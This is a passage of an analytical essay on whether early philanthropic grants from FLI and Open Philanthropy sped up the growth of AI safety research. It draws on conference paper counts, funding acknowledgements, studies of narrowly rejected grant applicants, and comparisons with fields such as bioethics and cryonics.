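The project that classified the three conferences tested this by searching the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement rather than a passing mention. About 600 papers, roughly a quarter, had a confirmed link to at least one name on the list.

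In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 per cent, not counting another 45 whose full text wasn't available. The 2019 count is too small to show the exact size of the fall, since two more or two fewer linked papers would have put that year's share anywhere between a third and three-quarters. The years in between are a safer comparison. Subtracting 2019 and 2026 from the overall totals leaves about 445 linked papers out of 1,340, or a third, so the linked share seems to have at least halved by 2026.

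The search covered a fixed list of names and could miss an acknowledgement near the end of a long paper. The project estimates that it missed around 10 per cent of links to organisations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 share from 16 to about 17 per cent. The share would return to its 2019 level only if the search had missed some 380 papers.

Linked papers multiplied by 30, while the conferences as a whole grew 4.4 times. If nobody outside the listed organisations had written a safety paper in 2026, safety's share would still have risen from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to about 1.3 per cent. But papers without a link rose from 4 to 804 and make up 85 per cent of the total increase.

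About one safety paper in twenty (120 papers) acknowledges Open Philanthropy, far more than any other donor. Ten papers acknowledge the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds, and eight acknowledge FLI, or about one in 300.

These numbers are a poor measure of what the early grants achieved. FLI's projects were due to end by about 2018, before the count begins, so it leaves out nearly everything they published directly. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers could have come from any of its grants up to 2026, most of which it made after 2017. Acknowledgements also record who funded a paper, but not who trained its authors. A professor whose doctorate at Berkeley was funded by Open Philanthropy, and who now pays students from a government grant, could easily appear unconnected to Open Philanthropy.

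### Outgrowing the founders

These findings are compatible with crediting the early grants. Seed funding is meant to start work that other people continue, so it would be disappointing if the first donors still paid for half the papers. Conference research now does much better than the Berkeley centre or MIRI at attracting independent support.

Some of the new research also clearly builds on earlier work. The largest topics in the conference count are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Alignment training includes learning from human preferences, which Christiano and his colleagues made practical in 2017. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 preprints on this family of methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of their authors probably never met an early grantee, because by then the method was a standard part of building a chatbot.

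MATS leads the most safety papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). If a paper counts for every organisation with at least one author on it, Google DeepMind comes first with 107. Mila was one of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grantees, though by the project's own account its method was generous to Mila. On McAleese's 2025 list, eight of the technical groups have leaders whom the early grants supported or who trained at the Berkeley centre. These groups include the centre itself, Gleave's FAR AI, Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT and LawZero, which Bengio set up in 2025. Together the eight have about 66 FTE, roughly a tenth of the technical total. That is a respectable result for a few grants, even if several of these people would have worked on safety anyway.

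That share is also only a tenth, and other causes explain the rest of the growth at least as well. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 97 per cent appeared in 2022 or later. The jump in 2024 looks like thousands of researchers reacting to the same event. If each generation had trained the next, the field would have grown more smoothly, since a doctorate takes years. The supervisors of 2019 produced nine papers that year, and they probably could not have trained enough researchers to write 999 papers by 2026.

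The topics also changed. More than half of Silva's safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models. By 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them, which is the sort of work that becomes useful when chatbots are widely used. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory that MIRI specialised in, fell from 18 per cent of safety papers to under 1 per cent. The number of papers on it rose slightly, from about six to about eight, but its share fell because work on other topics grew much faster. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers address the dangers that most worried the early funders, through work on deceptive AI, keeping control of it, testing for dangerous abilities or biological risk.

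*You Should Go to ML Conferences*, a post aimed at the safety community, describes parts of alignment and safety as "now completely mainstream" and counts about a third of ICML's best-paper awards as relevant. Yet safety researchers still needed persuading to attend. If the wider field had grown directly out of their community, they would presumably have been attending already.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences. The true figure is higher because many funders give general support and companies pay their own researchers. The survey also finds that philanthropists supplied nearly all of the field's grant money until 2020, and that government money overtook theirs around 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute alone accounts for about $159 million. Some of these sums are announced budgets that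 governments may not have spent yet, but they are large enough to make the field less dependent on one donor.

Both accounts are easier to accept if they apply to different groups of people. The organisations and researchers close to the early grants increased their output about 30-fold, which is very fast growth for any academic community. A much larger group of machine learning researchers then moved into neighbouring topics within two or three years. They used some of the community's methods and vocabulary, but mostly didn't need its money.

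It is unclear how much the newcomers relied on people already in the field. Citations could help settle this. If the unlinked papers of 2024 build mainly on work by early grantees and their students, the grants had a much wider influence than the acknowledgements suggest. If they mostly cite one another and the companies' technical reports, the newcomers probably started largely independently of that earlier work. The conference project has released its data and lists citation analysis as possible future work.

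## Testing what would have happened without the grants

Nobody ran an experiment when the early grants were made, so there is no comparison group of researchers who differ from the grantees only in not receiving a grant. The available substitutes are all rougher: Open Philanthropy's record of which FLI projects it thought would have gone ahead anyway, applicants who narrowly missed a grant, neighbouring topics that grew without these donors, and other donors' attempts to start other fields.

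### Which projects needed the round

When Open Philanthropy sorted FLI's 37 projects in April 2017, it also guessed which ones depended on the round. It clearly judged only nine, all promising, unlikely to have happened without the funding. It gave no opinion on this about the four projects it considered best for the growth of the field.

For many of the others it used phrases like "somewhat likely", which readers will interpret very differently. The table converts these phrases into rough chances that a project depended on the round. The percentages are guesses, meant only to show how much the answer can vary.

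| Group | Projects | Open Philanthropy's view of whether they would have happened anyway | Low guess that they needed the round | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially good for field growth | 4 | None given | 50% | 90% |
| Otherwise promising | 9 | Unlikely | 70% | 90% |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some | 20% | 60% |
| Effective altruism community | 8 | Somewhat likely | 20% | 50% |
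| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | None given, but it later funded both itself | 20% | 50% |
| Not described | 8 | None given | 20% | 70% |

Multiplying each group's size by its percentage and adding the results gives about 13 projects on the low guesses and 26 on the high ones, or between a third and 70 per cent of the round. Open Philanthropy's range is wide enough to be consistent with both the belief that the grants started the field, at the high end, and scepticism about it, at the low end.

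Weighting the projects by grant size would probably lower both figures. The largest award went to Bostrom's centre, which presumably belonged with either the policy projects or the effective altruism ones, and Open Philanthropy thought both groups depended less on FLI. Outsiders cannot calculate the weighted figures accurately because Open Philanthropy withheld most of the names.

Removing FLI's round is also different from removing all the early grants. Open Philanthropy said it might have funded the nine promising projects directly if FLI had not, though it was judging with what it knew in 2017, some of which it had learned from the round. Without FLI's competition, a few of these projects might therefore have started a year or two later with Open Philanthropy's money. If neither funder had paid for AI safety, the projects would not have had that fallback, so the nine look more dependent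 on the early grants as a whole than on FLI alone.

About eight of the 37 projects were "below the bar" until Open Philanthropy contributed. The table classifies projects differently, so these could fall in any of its groups. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the round would have funded these projects without its contribution. Two years later it was less sure, because FLI might have funded some of them by cutting other budgets. Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000, or about $148,000 per project if there were eight.

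Open Philanthropy's money had a second use, which that average does not show. Musk's donation could pay for only $2 million of work a year, for three years. Suppose the best proposals needed $2.5 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $1.5 million in the third, because some projects were short. The total would match Musk's $6 million, but his money would fall $500,000 short in the first year and leave $500,000 unspent in the third. Open Philanthropy's money could fill such gaps. Open Philanthropy also suggested that some applicants spread their budgets over more years, and many agreed. The top-up therefore also made Musk's money easier to spend, a benefit that a list of eight extra projects leaves out.

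Six of the eight projects had gone fairly well after a year, so FLI apparently still had decent proposals to fund when its money ran out, which is useful for deciding how large such a round should be. But the grantees wrote the progress reports themselves, and the reports can't show what the same researchers would have done if FLI had turned them down.

### Applicants who just missed

The researchers whom FLI turned down are the closest comparison to a world without the grants. Reviewers have trouble distinguishing the weakest proposals they accept from the strongest ones they reject, so applicants just above and below the cutoff should be about equally able and interested in the subject. If those who received grants are much more likely to be working on AI safety ten years later, the grant is probably part of the reason.

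Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, did this with Dutch researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. (The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) The method goes like this:

1. Reviewers score every applicant for a €250,000 early-career grant, and the funder pays everyone above a fixed line.
2. The analyst takes the applicants one or two places above the line and those one or two places below it.
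3. The analyst checks that the two groups had similar publication records before the decision.
4. The analyst follows both groups for years and compares them.

Some 26 per cent of the narrow winners later won a bigger mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had received about €180,000 more in funding than the losers, not counting the original grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent did, compared with 19 per cent of the losers). But they had not published more papers or received more citations.

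Much of the funding gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant. Only 40 per cent of them applied, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners, and this was not because the losers had left academia or the country. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry in 2015. It added money to FLI's round partly to avoid rejections that might leave talented applicants "demoralized or unmotivated" to work on AI safety.

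If FLI's grants worked like the Dutch ones, they might have kept people in the field without improving their research. That would achieve most of what a funder trying to build a field wanted, though it would disappoint one who wanted papers.

The Dutch gap may be unusually large, though. Across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20 per cent of applicants who narrowly won early-career funding received later funding, compared with 18 per cent of those who narrowly missed out. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that awards in Britain increased later research income but made no other difference to academic output across the whole sample. Among women, however, winners gained more citations and influence than those who lost.

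The comparison can easily mislead, as an American study shows. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a large medical research grant with 623 who narrowly missed. Missing out raised by about 12.6 percentage points the chance of disappearing from the funder's system over the next ten years. But the near-misses who remained wrote better-cited papers. Over the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the top 5 per cent in their field for citations, against 13.3 per cent of the winners' papers.

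Wang and colleagues argue that failure itself made people better, and that weaker candidates dropping out explains only part of the gap. Others suspect it explains most of the gap. Either way, someone who compared only the FLI applicants still working on AI safety could find the rejected ones doing better and conclude that the grants had hurt. A test of whether the grants built a field has to count everyone who applied, including those who left.

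### What FLI's near-misses could show

The proposals Dario Amodei chose look like a small ready-made sample for testing what would have happened without the grants. Open Philanthropy had the impression that the ten he helped through the first round of review would have failed without him. Four of them won grants, and the panel rejected four. The notes on the other two do not show whether the panel rejected them or the applicants had already withdrawn.

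Eight people are far too few to show whether the grants affected who stayed in AI safety. If four of the eight were still in the field today and the grants had made no difference, the chance that all four were winners would be 1 in 70, so that result would be fairly convincing. But the chance of at least three winners would be 17 in 70, or about a quarter, so a result of three winners and one loser could easily be luck. The panel also had reasons for preferring the four it funded, and Amodei's support doesn't make the two sets of proposals equal.

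All the finalists together would make a better sample. About a quarter of the nearly 300 applicants became finalists, or roughly 75, of whom 37 won grants and just under 40 did not. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the Dutch one, 10 per cent versus 26 per cent. A study of FLI's applicants could reliably detect only a larger effect, even if it used all the finalists, including some whom the panel rejected easily.

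In 2015, FLI shared the details of every proposal and the panel's written reports with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy could not publish the rejected proposals, and nobody appears to have published a follow-up of the rejected applicants. A researcher with the list of finalists could still find out what became of them without a survey, because papers and job histories are mostly public. Using old applications this way might require the applicants' consent.

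Later funders have not done much better. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit by an evaluation specialist new to the field, looked at 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, although all of them score applicants and reject most. According to a comment from MATS, one of the 17, Coefficient Giving has studied MATS's effects in detail several times but has never released the studies. The Long-Term Future Fund has described grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected, but it fictionalised them for anonymity, so outsiders can't trace the applicants.

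The usual substitute is to ask participants. In one MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field another way. The audit warns that programme staff can mistake their skill at choosing committed people for an effect on those people's careers. The same mistake is easy to make with FLI's list of winners, since Christiano and Steinhardt were committed before they applied.

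The audit raises another problem that a near-miss study would not solve. If a grant puts someone in a safety job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the field is no larger. This matters a lot in 2026, when by one estimate more than 2,000 fellows will finish research programmes. It probably mattered less in 2015, because few people were competing to work on the subject and a grant created a new position.

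Even a perfect near-miss study would compare winning with losing, but the question is whether FLI should have held the competition. Suppose half the finalists would have worked on AI safety without the round. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the winners do so, but only 40 per cent of the losers, because rejection discouraged some of them. The study would find a gap of 20 points, though the grants raised the winners' share by only 10. There were also about seven rejected applicants for every winner, so even a small discouraging effect on each could cancel the gain. If the round instead made the subject respectable for everybody, the losers benefited too, and the gap would understate the round's effect.

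### Neighbouring topics

Another approach is to compare AI safety with related areas of AI research that grew without these donors. If safety grew no faster than those areas, the grants probably added little to the total amount of safety research.

Adversarial robustness seems a natural choice because researchers were working on it before 2015 and did not need to worry about superintelligence to find it interesting. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the 2026 classification of papers at three machine learning conferences, robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. So as the early grants were ending, much of what counted as AI safety at these conferences was a subject that ordinary machine learning researchers already cared about.

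Robustness research is an imperfect comparison because the early grants also supported work on it. Steinhardt's FLI-supported workshop and Dietterich's project both dealt with unfamiliar inputs. If these efforts helped robustness research grow, treating it as a field the grants didn't affect would understate their effect.

Research on fairness, or whether AI systems treat groups of people equally, is less closely connected to the grants. None of the largest early grants funded it. The researchers are also mostly different people, since about 83 per cent of co-author links in AI ethics and AI safety are between researchers in the same field. Fairness and related subjects have their own conferences, and Silva's sample for 2020 to 2025 includes 1,708 papers from conferences on ethics and society.

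Fairness research grew into a community concerned with harm from AI without FLI or Open Philanthropy, which supports the argument that AI safety research would have grown anyway. But fairness researchers could point to harm that was already happening, such as unfair loan decisions. In 2015 nobody could point to a victim of an AI system that deceived its overseers, so the growth of fairness research is weak evidence that research on deception would have appeared without the grants.

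Another test is to compare Britain, a main recipient of the early grants, with Germany, which was not. On ETO's broad definition of AI safety, German output rose by 139 per cent between 2019 and 2024, slightly more than Britain's 119 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the grants did not give British research lasting momentum, because the definition includes so much engineering that a few dozen people working on advanced AI would hardly affect the total. The period also starts four years after FLI's awards, so any early jump in Britain is already in the baseline.

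A careful version of this test would choose the neighbours by rule. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* matches each prizewinning topic with five others that had been developing in the same way before the prize, then checks whether their growth diverges afterwards. In the subset of topics whose funding was examined, 76 per cent of the matched topics also had grants from the same American medical agency. Similar topics tend to attract funding from the same sources, so it is hard to find a close match that went unfunded.

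AI safety has an even more basic problem, because the method needs a trend from before the grants and two small institutes did nearly all the work in 2014. As late as 2019, there were only nine safety papers at the three conferences. The field's subject matter also changed. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* classifies 67 per cent of the field's notable events from 2005 to 2013 as foundations or strategy, but only 6 per cent of those from 2024 to 2026. A neighbouring field that resembled AI safety in 2014 would therefore be a poor comparison for what AI safety later became.

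### Other young fields

Open Philanthropy published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), historical comparisons it had made for its own use. Muehlhauser chose the cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016 and partly because good histories existed. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly but describes his accounts of the others as quick impressions.

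Bioethics is the encouraging case. From the 1960s, new treatments such as heart transplants, and later scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Philosophers and theologians took them up. Foundations paid for much of the early work, including the first two major institutes, and Muehlhauser puts the total at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Before adjusting for inflation, that is close to the total for the early AI safety grants, excluding funding for OpenAI.

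When government commissions and courts turned to medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were ready and became the recognised experts. Medical schools needed them too. None of the 94 schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, the bioethicists had written the textbook, and 84 per cent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics.

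Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he says this is hard to know. Events outside the donors' control also contributed a great deal to its growth. Money and scandals were not enough where the medical profession already controlled the subject. Europe had the same new medical technology, but according to a history Muehlhauser quotes, its medical societies had kept control of medical ethics, and would-be bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities.

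AI safety in 2015 looked more like the American case. Machine learning researchers had left the subject alone, and FLI and Open Philanthropy paid people to take it up. American doctors largely stayed out of bioethics, but machine learning researchers later joined AI safety in large numbers, after ChatGPT, and now write most of its conference papers. The early donors may have helped start AI safety without its founders gaining nearly as much control over the subject as the bioethicists gained over theirs.

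By contrast, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed small, although philanthropists sustained both for decades. Cryonics is the freezing of people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and they were rude about scientists in neighboring fields, who shut them out. According to a cryonicist, whose account may be biased, researchers who studied the effects of cold on living tissue changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists from joining, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

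Both ideas may be unworkable. Muehlhauser admits that this alternative could explain everything, and he is very uncertain whether the quarrels mattered.

Still, AI safety was at some risk of the same treatment, since Bostrom's popular book had irritated AI researchers before the subject had many technical papers. FLI then funded people like Dietterich, the president of AAAI, whom the profession would have found much harder to exclude. Besides paying for research, the grants may have helped protect the subject from exclusion, though the Puerto Rico conference had already won the support of leading AI researchers for far less money.

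The American conservative legal movement is a useful comparison because similar donors tried different methods for related ends. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, spread quickly through seminars, fellowships and university centres. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989, which helped it enter leading law schools, and other schools then felt pressure to follow. Conservative public-interest law firms did badly at first. They organised themselves by region and relied on local businessmen, who dropped their principles when government action helped their own companies. A critical report in 1980 helped persuade the foundations to change course. How donors spent the money evidently mattered, and the early AI safety grants, which funded university projects and a new academic centre, look more like the successful funding of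 law and economics.

How long a funder persists may also matter. *Turning Risk Appetite Into Impact* (2026) describes how Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932, put about 80 per cent of its budget into molecular biology for about two decades. In the first five years, many key experiments barely worked or did not run. By 1965 the field had produced 18 Nobel prizes, and Rockefeller had funded 15 of the winners, on average about twenty years before their prizes. FLI's projects lasted at most three years. By Weaver's standard they were a pilot, and the serious commitment came with Open Philanthropy's later renewals.

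The Nobel count is less impressive as evidence that the money created the field. A foundation that spends most of its science budget on one small subject for twenty years will have funded nearly every good researcher in it, whether or not they needed the help. Acknowledgements of Open Philanthropy in AI safety papers have the same weakness as evidence.

Large early donors were not always necessary, either. The environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mostly on money from many small donors. They are movements rather than research fields, so the comparison is loose. But together with cryonics, they show that early philanthropy alone doesn't determine whether a field forms.

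### How many years the grants might have gained

None of these comparisons gives a number for the speed-up, but a simple formula converts a given effect on the field's size into a head start in years. If the grants made the field *m* times as large as it would have been, and the field grows by a fraction *r* each year, the head start is ln *m* / ln(1 + *r*) years, the time a field growing at that rate takes to multiply by *m*.

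A curve fitted to estimates of the number of technical safety staff shows growth of about 21 per cent a year. If the grants doubled the size of the field, then at that rate they advanced it by about 3.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.21). The estimates themselves doubled between 2022 and 2025, which gives a similar result, since a field half as large in 2025 would have been three years behind.

Doubling is only an assumption, and a generous one given the number of people who can be traced to the grants. Groups led by early grantees or by former students of the Berkeley centre employ roughly a tenth of technical staff. If none of those jobs had existed without the grants and nobody else had filled the gap, the field would be about seven months behind where it is now.

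The head start also shrinks as outsiders arrive. Suppose that the grants doubled the part of the field with visible ties to safety organisations and their funders, and had no effect on anyone else. The share of conference papers with such ties then determines how much difference the grants make to the whole:

| Share of safety papers with a tie | Size of the field compared with no grants | Head start at 21% growth |
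|---|---|---|
| 100% (imaginary case) | 2 times | 3.6 years |
| 56% (2019) | 1.38 times | 1.7 years |
| 33% (2020–2025 together) | 1.2 times | 11 months |
| 16% (2026) | 1.09 times | 5 months |

The 2019 figure is based on nine papers, and the table applies a growth rate for staff to shares of papers. The number of papers has grown much faster than staff, multiplying by about two and a half every year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate even a doubling takes only nine months, so a field growing this quickly would soon make up for a late start.

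The weakest assumption is that the grants did nothing for the newcomers. If one in ten of the 2026 papers without a tie exist only because of the earlier work, the head start rises from five months to about eleven. The size of that indirect influence, which nobody has measured, therefore matters more to the answer than anything FLI's own projects published.

Someone from MATS replied to the audit that getting people into the field a few months or years sooner can still be worth funding if something important happens in the meantime. They wrote that the programme's main goal is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, and that with perhaps only a few years left before AGI, "every MATS cohort counts". On that view, getting someone into the field in 2026 is a real gain even if they would have entered anyway in 2029.

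History gives the argument some support. The bioethicists benefited from having done their work before the commissions met, and the early laws and rulings they influenced still matter. Muehlhauser describes the economists who favoured free markets in much the same way. They spent decades developing their ideas, and were ready with an alternative when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited the existing policies. (He also thinks it helped enormously that their ideas suited big business.)

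For AI safety, the comparable event so far is the release of ChatGPT. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 2017 could finish in 2022, just as companies and governments started looking for people who understood the subject, while one who began two years later would have been only halfway through. Both might count the same in a 2026 headcount, but only the first could have led a team in 2023.

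But an early start helps only if the work helps. A participant in the discussion of the audit pointed out that people in AI safety still seriously disagree about whether learning from human feedback, the field's most widely used product, has been good or bad for safety. If it was bad, it would have been better to get it later.
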